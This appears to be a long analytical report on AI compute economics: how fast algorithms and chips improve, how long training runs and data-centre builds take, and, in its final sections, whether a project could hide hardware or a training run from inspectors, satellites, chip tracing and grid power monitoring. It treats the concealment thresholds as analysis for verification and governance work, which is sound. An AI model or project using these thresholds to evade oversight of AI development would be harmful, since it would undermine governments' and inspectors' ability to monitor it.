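Other estimates differ widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at only 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several scores on an index of ability, and estimates that it fell about 60-fold a year under the main weighting of those scores.

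Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software progress, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. The evidence is poor, Ho explains, partly because few models have both a known training compute and a score on a test that stayed useful for years, so some trends rest on a handful of data points. The estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's reasoning and behaviour. Some statistical methods assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false.

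Much of the measured gain may come from better data, some of it produced by other AI models. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained with the help of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. Such savings are available only after someone has trained the larger model. The highest estimates of algorithmic progress may therefore describe how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls, and a project that hopes to be first should expect slower progress. Some other gains may appear only in very large training runs.

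The table combines the 49 per cent hardware rate with different rates of algorithmic progress. The second column is 1/*g*. The third is ln 10 ÷ *g*, the time until a run that costs $10 billion today costs $1 billion.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Longest run worth starting | Wait for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (better chips only) | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.6-fold | 14 months | 2.7 years |
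| 3-fold | 8 months | 18 months |
| 10-fold | 4.4 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2.7 months | 6 months |

The faster hardware progress lowers Epoch AI's 2025 limit only slightly, from 8.6 to 8 months, if algorithms still improve threefold a year. The uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve matters far more. If Ho's best guess is right, the limit is only a little above the 90 to 100 days that large runs have typically taken, so developers have little to gain from longer runs.

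The limit is also shorter if budgets grow and chips can be added mid-run. If each year budgets keep growing 3.5-fold, chips improve by 49 per cent and algorithms improve threefold, the equation that produced the 10.2-month result gives a limit of about six months.

### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

In 2023 a student in a mentoring programme between Epoch AI and the Harvard AI Safety Team tested the model against past training runs. Merging several of Epoch AI's datasets gave 746 runs, but most had no recorded length, which left 95 for most of the analysis. The student estimated the compute in each run from its length, the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 0.3, and took the hardware cost to be the purchase price of all the chips.

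The longest run in the data lasted six months. This exceeded the tightest limit tested, 5.4 months, but none of the looser ones, which began at about nine months. The model was worse at explaining how developers decide. Developers who time their runs to get better hardware should be using new chips, but the average run used a chip released two and a half years earlier. These chips provided about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. Runs above 10²⁰ FLOP used even older chips, about three years old on average.

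The data also did not show the trade-off that the model assumes, in which longer runs use worse chips than shorter runs in the same year because they have to start earlier. The student found this relationship only in 2016, for which there were just four runs. New chips come out every one to two years, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware.

The student also found that longer runs got much more computing per dollar, and concluded that most developers could have gained by training for longer. This evidence is weaker because the calculation counts the full price of the chips against every run, so a one-week run looks very wasteful even if its owner used the same chips for something else the next week.

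Members of EleutherAI, a group that develops open AI models, told the student that researchers could not plan around progress because it was too hard to predict. They also said that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through. The student was more than 95 per cent confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, but thought its upper limits were plausible.

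A researcher who worked on Epoch AI's model later defended it as an upper limit on the length of training runs. The researcher agreed that other considerations affect how long developers train, but thought they mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. Run lengths had grown by about 30 per cent a year over the previous decade, a rate that would lead to nine-month runs by 2030. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year to hold while chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

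The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. In the student's data, developers do not time their runs by the formula, and the reply does not claim that they do. Later evidence also supports the point about old chips. Epoch AI found that developers were still using recent chip designs to train some of the ten largest models a median of 3.9 years after the designs' release, although this rests on only five designs. A developer that has already paid for such chips has less reason to wait for new ones than it would in the model.

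The model is therefore useful as a rough upper limit on how long a run will last, but poor at predicting when a particular project will start. It applies least well to projects with unusual aims. For example, a group that wants to hide its work might accept a much longer run on fewer chips.

### Rivals, budgets and rents

If a project can afford only a tenth of the chips it needs for a 100-day training run, starting now would mean training for 1,000 days, or about 33 months. If only chips improve, waiting would bring the finish forward by just a few days. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the project would finish soonest by waiting about 11 months and then training for 8, for a total of 19 months.

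A rival with ten times as much money can do the same run now and finish in 100 days. A poor project does better by waiting than by starting too small, but waiting does not help it catch a rich one. By the time a $10 billion run costs $1 billion, the leaders will probably have moved well past it. At about $5 per chip-hour, $10 billion pays for roughly 3×10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as the largest runs of 2026. If the leaders' training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, they will reach the equivalent of that run in about five months, while a project with a fixed budget of $1 billion would take 18 months.

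A project with a new design that nobody else knows about may be able to wait, because its rivals are not working on the same system. But much of the usual algorithmic progress comes from thousands of researchers improving language models, and they cannot improve a design they have never seen. If the project makes no improvements of its own, it has to rely on better chips and wait close to six years for a tenfold fall in cost. Somebody else may well have the same idea in that time.

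Growing budgets shorten the wait for companies that can raise them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the budget for a single run grows 3.5-fold a year while chips improve by 49 per cent and algorithms threefold, a company that can spend $1 billion today can afford, in ten months, a run that would cost $10 billion today. Nearly half of that gain depends on money from investors and customers, who can withdraw it much faster than progress in chips could reverse.

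Epoch AI's hardware rate uses purchase prices, but a project that rents chips can face the opposite trend, as happened for most of 2026. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an hour on an H100 cost 22 per cent more in early September than a month before, apparently because companies that could not get newer chips were turning to older ones. At the average rate of progress, that increase cancelled about six months of improvement in chips. Rents fell in November, so a project would have had to guess which way they would move.

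In principle, a developer that rents chips has a stronger reason to wait than one that buys them. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a renter can wait until just before its deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. They think this works only if the training run needs a small fraction of the available capacity. A developer planning a very large run would have trouble finding enough chips for a short period, and minimum lease terms could make it pay for months it did not need.

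Uncertainty also favours shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues borrow the idea from investing that people who are unsure about the future should avoid tying up money in long projects. Long runs also give hardware more time to fail. When Meta trained its OPT model, it could not keep a cluster of 128 machines running continuously for more than a day or two.

A project can do useful work while it waits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can adopt AI fully now, try a small pilot, or wait for better systems. Faster expected progress can strengthen the case for waiting over full adoption now, especially if the company could not easily upgrade what it installed. But what the company would learn by using the technology can outweigh the benefit of waiting. Similarly, a project that intends to train a large model can put off the expensive run while it trains small versions and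 learns to operate a cluster. This work is useful if its lessons still apply to the larger system.

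## How long building new capacity takes

A project that can't rent enough chips, and doesn't want to wait for better ones, can build its own data centre. Most AI developers buy their chips from Nvidia or another supplier rather than design them. The fastest US builders now take well over a year to go from empty land to a data centre at full scale, and others take about three years.

Builders describe the size of a site by its electrical power. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *IT power* is what the computers can draw. Total facility power also includes cooling and other equipment, which add 20 to 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, for example, has about 0.8 GW of IT power and 1.2 GW in total. It is often unclear which figure an announcement gives.

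### Money, land and permits

A data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion, and land, buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and labour for the other $14 billion. Few AI developers have that much cash, so most depend on lenders.

Anthropic borrowed indirectly, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Investors have since committed nearly that much in loans, mostly to companies set up to own the equipment and buildings:

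- A loan of $34.5 billion buys more than 1 GW of Google's chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive.
- Loans of $15.2 billion pay for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

Broadcom and Google, two richer companies that profit from the chips, carry part of the risk. Broadcom would cover most losses on $30 billion of the first loan if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gives similar support for Fluidstack's rent. The largest block of debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unbacked part pays 8.5 per cent.

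Epoch AI concludes that credit is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers, but The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, called capital the main bottleneck. Both could be right about different borrowers. Anthropic had fast-growing revenue and two very large guarantors, and a newcomer with an untested design would have neither. Credit could also tighten for everyone. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

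A usable site requires more than money, because large power connections, permits and builders who are ready to start are scarce, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic and Fluidstack saved time by working with several developers that already had these.

Local opposition is making new sites harder to find. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI's partners plan a small data centre, has banned any future ones, and that residents have opposed a much larger site in Michigan. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. These votes will probably affect the choice of future sites more than projects already well under way.

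### Why builders bring their own power

Power from the grid has the longest lead time of any part of a data centre. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives about five years for a typical solar, wind or battery project, including permits and studies of its effect on the grid, and about ten years for a transmission line. The waiting list for gas turbines runs into the early 2030s. The utility AEP Ohio had to temporarily stop connecting new data centres because it couldn't keep up with demand.

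Many builders generate electricity on site to avoid the queue for a grid connection. At least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, the building programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will use their own gas plants for this reason. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres across the industry. Much of it will probably arrive late or not at all because of the turbine backlog.

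Builders also accept worse equipment to save time. Simple turbines and engines, which waste more fuel than a modern gas plant, make up about 80 per cent of the on-site capacity at Anthropic's contracted data centres. Builders accept the waste because chips left idle waiting for power earn no rent. Abilene was designed for about 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At $10 per chip-hour, the low end of what large customers were paying SpaceX in late 2026, those chips would earn about $2.9 billion a month. Anthropic recently agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators, or $2 billion per gigawatt. At that price, generators for all of Abilene would cost less than one month's rent.

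SpaceX's Colossus 2 has relied heavily on gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* that Elon Musk did not announce a large connection to the public grid until 29 November 2026. That was 21 months after work on the site began.

A grid connection also needs a substation, where transformers reduce the voltage of the incoming power. At Abilene, an existing 200 MW substation could supply the first two buildings. The new 1 GW substation was unfinished when the first building opened, but looked complete in satellite images taken ten months later, in July 2026.

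### Buildings, cooling, chips and testing

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, company statements and permits to date the rest of the process. Workers began clearing land in May 2024. Nvidia's chips started arriving in June 2025, and the first of eight buildings was fully running in late September, 16 months after clearing began. The third and fourth buildings took about as long. The site had around 3,000 workers in July 2025.

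Cooling takes up much of the construction work. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat to large chillers outside.

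When it lacks better information, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre. In that time, crews fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. The first building at Abilene reached full operation, with 50,000 chips, about three months after its first chip deliveries.

Operators then have to find the faulty parts. New hardware fails more often in its first weeks because of manufacturing defects and installation mistakes, and failures continue after that. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses Meta's experience with Llama 3.1 to estimate that an H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour, and one with 400,000 would have one every seven or eight minutes.

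Developers save the state of the model regularly so that a failure doesn't ruin the run. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too seldom means repeating more work after each failure. If a save takes time *c*, the cluster has *g* chips, and each fails at a rate *λ*, the best interval between saves is:

**√(2*c* ÷ *g*λ)**

For Meta's 16,384 chips and saves that take 2.5 seconds, the best interval between saves is about four minutes, and the run loses roughly 2 per cent of its time. Epoch AI concludes that failures won't prevent much larger runs, though the engineering remains difficult. Testing therefore probably adds weeks or months to a project, not years.

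In late 2026, getting power is the slowest step for a new site that depends on the grid. For a project that has secured its own generators, as at Abilene, construction can be the slowest step. A builder that starts with a suitable empty building and spare generators can avoid both delays and then needs only cooling equipment and chips.

### Chip factories, memory and lithography

Buying chips quickly means taking them from other customers, because the factories can't increase output much within a year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. Such a factory needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and it delivers a few dozen a year.

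AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed next to the processor to supply it with data. Huawei has the support of the Chinese government and plenty of electricity, but a shortage of HBM holds it back. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. Chinese memory factories should reduce that ratio to about 11 by 2028.

Forecasters disagree about whether chips or power will limit the industry. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, the United States can add 20 GW of power a year without much trouble, and processors and memory will be the bottleneck by 2030. According to a Stanford course page, energy is the limit, because energy capacity grows by 15 per cent a year and chip production by 45 per cent.

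The comparison of growth rates is weak evidence that power will run out. Epoch AI expects US AI data centres to need only about 5 per cent of the country's average power generation by late 2027, so they can grow much faster than the whole grid. Getting enough power to one place on time is harder. Patel's view seems more likely for total AI capacity over several years, but power is still the first concern for a single project starting now.

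### How much one gigawatt can train

Abilene provides a convenient example. Epoch AI estimates that its 824 MW of IT power supports chips with a combined peak of 2.02×10²¹ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. A full gigawatt of the same hardware would consist of about 485,000 Blackwell chips, equal to 1.24 million H100s, with a peak of 2.45×10²¹. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 100-day run would do:

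**2.45×10²¹ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 8.5×10²⁷ FLOP**

This is more than eight times the compute of the largest runs of 2026, or about four times if the developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic. The result depends heavily on the type of chip:

| Site | H100-equivalents per GW of IT power | 100-day run per GW, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon's chips) | 0.79 million | 5.4×10²⁷ FLOP |
| Colossus 1 (a mix of Nvidia generations) | 0.81 million | 5.6×10²⁷ FLOP |
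| Abilene (Blackwell) | 1.24 million | 8.5×10²⁷ FLOP |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (future chips, projected) | 2.5 million | 1.7×10²⁸ FLOP |

If the gigawatt is total facility power, the site can do only two-thirds to five-sixths as much computing. Better chips also explain why the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months.

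### Announced and delivered schedules

The histories of four large sites show how much the starting point matters. The figures come from Epoch AI's pages on each site, including Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*:

| Site | Work began | First computing | IT power in late 2026 | Full size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 2024 | 122 days later | 340 MW | 340 MW, $12.9 billion |
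| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in early 2027, $58.0 billion |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 824 MW | 824 MW, $31.2 billion |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | January 2028 (forecast) | None | 2,064 MW, $78.2 billion |

xAI built Colossus 1 quickly because it started with an existing building. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by Measured AI, describes how the company filled a disused Electrolux appliance factory with 100,000 H100s. xAI also used gas-fired power to avoid waiting for the grid. Others had reportedly told the company to expect the build to take two years.

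Colossus 2 also began with an existing building. In its filing to sell shares, SpaceX said the first cluster there took 91 days, compared with about two years for an ordinary 100 MW site on new land, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. Epoch AI's dates imply 233 days from the first land clearing to the first cluster. Both figures could be correct if SpaceX started counting later, such as when it began installing equipment, but outsiders had much longer than 91 days to notice the project.

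Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure must leave out the chips, because Epoch AI's estimates work out at about $38 million per megawatt with the computers included.

The Abilene data center has run a few months late. Its builder, Crusoe, planned to reach 1.2 GW by mid-2026, two years after construction started. In April, Epoch AI projected completion in the third quarter. On 10 September, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Extrapolating from the pace of the earlier buildings, Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site.

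Quartz (2026) reported in May that five gigawatt-scale sites were due to open that year, and that Colossus 2 was meant to reach a gigawatt within 12 months of starting. It took between 13 and 16 months. By late November, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had clearly passed a gigawatt of facility power, and Abilene probably had too. The next two, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, were probably still below that level.

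Even forecasts a few months ahead can be too optimistic. In June, Epoch AI expected the Prometheus data center to have a million H100-equivalents by October, but in November it estimated 770,000. It also expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to open in mid-November with 990,000. About a week later, Cedar Rapids wasn't among the five largest sites, so it must have had fewer than 769,000.

Hyperion is more typical of a very large site built from scratch. Meta began clearing the land in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, and the site still had no working AI chips in late 2026. If the first phase opens as forecast, it will have taken about three years. Fortune (2026) found that Meta had already bought another 1,400 acres for expansion and that work there was under way. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the projects Epoch AI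 follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

The largest projects are still mostly planned rather than built. Stargate aims for more than 9 GW by 2029, but only its Abilene site was operating in April 2026. SpaceX expects to add about 13 GW in 2027. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, think this is possible and have identified over 9 GW of it, but only 3.6 GW was under construction in early November. Colossus 2 took 21 months to reach 1.2 GW of IT power, so SpaceX would have to build roughly ten times as much in 12 months.

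### How much faster a government could go

A government could provide money, put its orders first and override some local objections. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the United States could achieve if it combined the country's AI hardware in one project. They considered two ways to work out the size:

- The Apollo programme cost 0.8 per cent of US economic output at its peak, equal to about $244 billion a year today. Spending that for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware that improves by 30 per cent a year, would pay for a 100-day run of 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP.
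- Taking over most of the chips that Nvidia was likely to sell in the country would provide about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3×10²⁹ FLOP.

One estimate is that a training run could reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, around 200 times the largest runs of 2026 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Combining existing hardware, without building more, would bring progress forward by about a year.

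Berg and Ho thought the project would need 7.4 GW in one place. New power plants of more than 3 GW normally take about five years to build, but companies already planned to open 8.8 GW of gas plants in 2027. The government could direct this power to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

The power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho appear to have assumed that chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed use only about 40 per cent of their maximum power, but chips still use a lot of power while waiting for data. 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 GW of IT power with Abilene's hardware, and about 11 GW even with the chips projected for Hyperion. The planned gas plants couldn't supply either amount.

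The industry has grown faster than expected. The US share of the world's AI chips is estimated at 36 to 47 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, including chips not yet installed. Epoch AI reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of US output in early 2026, well above the Apollo programme's share. A government would therefore gain more by taking control of chips that companies already own than by increasing its spending. It would then have to link many sites, since even the largest holds only 3 or 4 per cent of these chips.

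Some delays would remain no matter how much power the government had. Berg and Ho note that developers test a much larger run through a series of smaller ones, each of which takes time. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips.

### Building gives notice, reassignment may not

A project that has to build its own cluster gives rivals and governments time to react. Colossus 1, the shortest example, took four months to build, and building on empty land usually takes more than a year. During that time lenders, utilities, permit offices and neighbours learn about the project, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. Observers may still not know what the owner intends to train.

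A company that already has a fleet of chips can act much sooner than one that has to build new capacity. Its chips are installed, tested and connected, and operators can already interrupt low-priority jobs when they need machines for something else. Moving a large block of chips from serving customers' requests to a training run would probably take days if the network were suitable for training.

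Existing leases can slow this down. If SpaceX wanted all of Colossus 2 for its own run, it would have to give Anthropic the 90 days' notice their agreement requires, or persuade Anthropic to leave sooner.

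## Whether a large project can get and use hardware in secret

A project might want to hide its idea, its hardware, its training run or its finished model. Hardware is the hardest to hide, because a large cluster needs a building, a lot of electricity and many thousands of chips bought from suppliers. The other three leave much less physical evidence, so outsiders mostly learn about them from people involved.

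### Who learns of a new idea

Researchers can test an idea on a few chips, and the test would not show up in satellite images or sales records. The idea is more likely to leak through employees, their friends, or spies. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 people for *America's Superintelligence Project*, including researchers at leading AI laboratories and former intelligence officers. They found Silicon Valley gossip a surprisingly reliable guide to what the laboratories would do next. They also concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading US laboratory.

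China might hear of an advance at OpenAI before the US government does. US agencies cannot freely spy on American companies, and a former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories tried to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to officials.

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, which outsiders cannot check, and the report argues for much tighter security. The evidence is still a reason to doubt that a large laboratory could keep an important idea from its rivals for years. A small group might keep a secret more easily, since fewer people would know it.

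### How outsiders find data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres describes how researchers find them from public evidence, starting with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Large AI data centres usually have cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby, which together distinguish them from warehouses and factories.

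In one case, the researchers learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like Amazon's site in Indiana.

Local permits add details that images can't show. Backup generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit. The application may list the number of generators, the owner and plans for later buildings. Researchers can also estimate a site's power use by counting the fans on its cooling units. Where they had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

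On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. In November 2025, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put the share at 15 per cent. The capacity missing from the database is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, covers the United States best, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024.

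Chip sales provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership combines Nvidia's earnings with analysts' estimates and the capital spending of large customers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace most of the others too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

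Even a secret government project would probably leave sales records. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Sales records are less useful for tracing chips that change hands illegally. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

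Harris and Harris suggest watching the supply of other parts as well. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* explains that China makes many of the world's generators and transformers, so if foreign customers start waiting longer for them, China may be diverting parts to its own data centres. Longer waits would be weak evidence by themselves, because the building boom elsewhere also causes them.

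### How likely a hidden site is to be found

Satellites are most useful for finding large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, and they conclude that detection is much harder below this size. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

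They do not estimate how likely observers are to find such a site, or how soon. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A project that matched the largest runs of 2026 at one site would need about 150,000 H100s, which is above even the uncertain range.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much hardware China could hide from a joint US–Chinese system of inspections. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that inspectors would find most chips in giant data centres and trace the rest through customer records. The group expects them to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to the full estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per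 cent of the world's AI computing capacity without the US getting unambiguous evidence. The group is 80 per cent confident in this range.

If the world has 50 to 65 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, that is roughly 50,000 to 900,000 of them. The upper part of the range would be enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate assumes that the US carries out its side of the plan competently, and members of the group had different intuitions about the estimate. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure, with about 99 per cent of AI computing in large data centres that governments could declare, but they are summarising an interview about the same plan, so this is not independent support.

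Another approach is to look for unexplained electricity use. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a training run split among many small sites in the United States. The smallest has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. Such a load would stand out on its own meter because it is large and runs day and night. Parshall therefore asks how many inspections it would take to find one on a bigger electricity customer's premises. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to be candidates.

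If *K* of *N* candidate sites contain hidden chips and inspectors visit *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about:

**1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)^*n***

A two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 131 of the small sites. With 5,300 inspections over those two years, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 131/235,000)^5,300, or about 95 per cent. Parshall calculates how many inspections a year would give this chance for runs of different sizes:

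| Training compute | Small sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, any one of which could expose the project. Shortening a run would not make it harder to catch, because finishing in a tenth of the time would take ten times as many sites. The same yearly rate of inspections would then be about as likely to find one of them before the run ended.

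These figures assume that inspectors can enter any candidate building and always recognise the chips inside. Parshall also leaves out electricity generated away from the public grid, which many AI builders now use. But utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, which Parshall estimates was enough for some 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

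Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more sceptical about electricity as a clue. Around 500 data centres worldwide already draw more than 10 megawatts, so high power use does not show that a building contains AI chips. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the power needed for a cluster of a given capacity halves about every 18 months. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves.

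Scher and Thiergart's objection applies most strongly to observers who have only power data. Parshall uses power data to choose which buildings to inspect, so ordinary data centres would take up some of the inspectors' time but would not defeat the method. Either way, finding small sites would require cooperation from utilities and a legal right to enter buildings. Without these, outside observers can reliably find only large sites.

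### What a known data centre reveals about its training runs

Outsiders who know how many chips a site has can calculate the largest training run it could do in a given time. They usually cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know which company uses a site, because the contracts between developers and cloud companies are often secret.

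Developers sometimes publish their total capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These totals show that OpenAI had enough capacity for a very large run, but not whether it was doing one.

A cloud provider is in a better position to notice. It knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has, how they are connected and how long the lease lasts. Parshall cites recent work by Kimpson and colleagues showing that changes in a facility's power use over time can be used to tell training from inference. Power data would not reveal which method the customer was using or how capable the model had become. Only the developer's own staff, or someone who had broken into its systems, would be likely to know those things.

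### How secrecy changes the three options

Renting is the fastest way for a newcomer to get hardware, but at least one other company will then know about the project. That company may be a competitor, as SpaceX is to Anthropic, and it may make the deal public, as SpaceX did in its share prospectus. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says that shared data centres make security weaknesses easier to exploit, and that tenants must take whatever space they can find. A landlord may never learn what the tenant is training, but it will know if a little-known company has rented 50,000 chips for six months.

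A project that builds its own data center instead of renting one has no landlord who knows about it, but lenders, suppliers, construction workers and local officials would know. Construction also allows more time for someone to spot the site in satellite images. Observers would probably know about a project on the scale of the data center in Abilene, Texas, long before it could train a model.

A project that waits for computing to get cheaper doesn't need a large cluster that others could find, but it has to keep its idea secret for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the idea leaks or a rival discovers it independently. If chips and algorithms both improve at recent rates, the cost of a run falls tenfold in about 18 months, and the secret has a 72 per cent chance of lasting that long. If only chips improve, the wait is nearly six years and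 the chance falls to 27 per cent. A project may face the longer wait if nobody else is improving its design.

A company that already has a large fleet avoids most of these problems. Everyone knows it has the chips, and moving some of them to a new project requires no permit, loan or construction. Customers might notice tighter limits on their use, but rising demand could just as easily cause these. Companies that own their data centres, such as Google, have no landlord to notice a change. OpenAI rents most of its capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, but these companies already expect it to train large models.

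### Can a model trained in secret still surprise people?

In an online discussion of *The longest training run*, one of its authors said that the analysis made it unlikely that highly capable models trained for years in secret would catch people off guard. Under the waiting rule, a rival could start later and still finish first. At the current growth rates Parshall uses, no run longer than about four and a half months is worth starting.

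This is a good argument against runs that last for years, at least while the field is moving quickly, but it is weaker if progress slows. Parshall estimates that the longest worthwhile run would be about two years under an international agreement that held back chips, algorithms and spending. Such an agreement would need inspections partly because it would make long secret runs more attractive.

The argument also doesn't cover models trained in a few months, which is how long the largest known runs take. A developer can train such a model on chips that everyone knows it has, then use it privately for as long as it likes. Several events in 2026 show that outsiders may not learn what such a model can do until its developer tells them.

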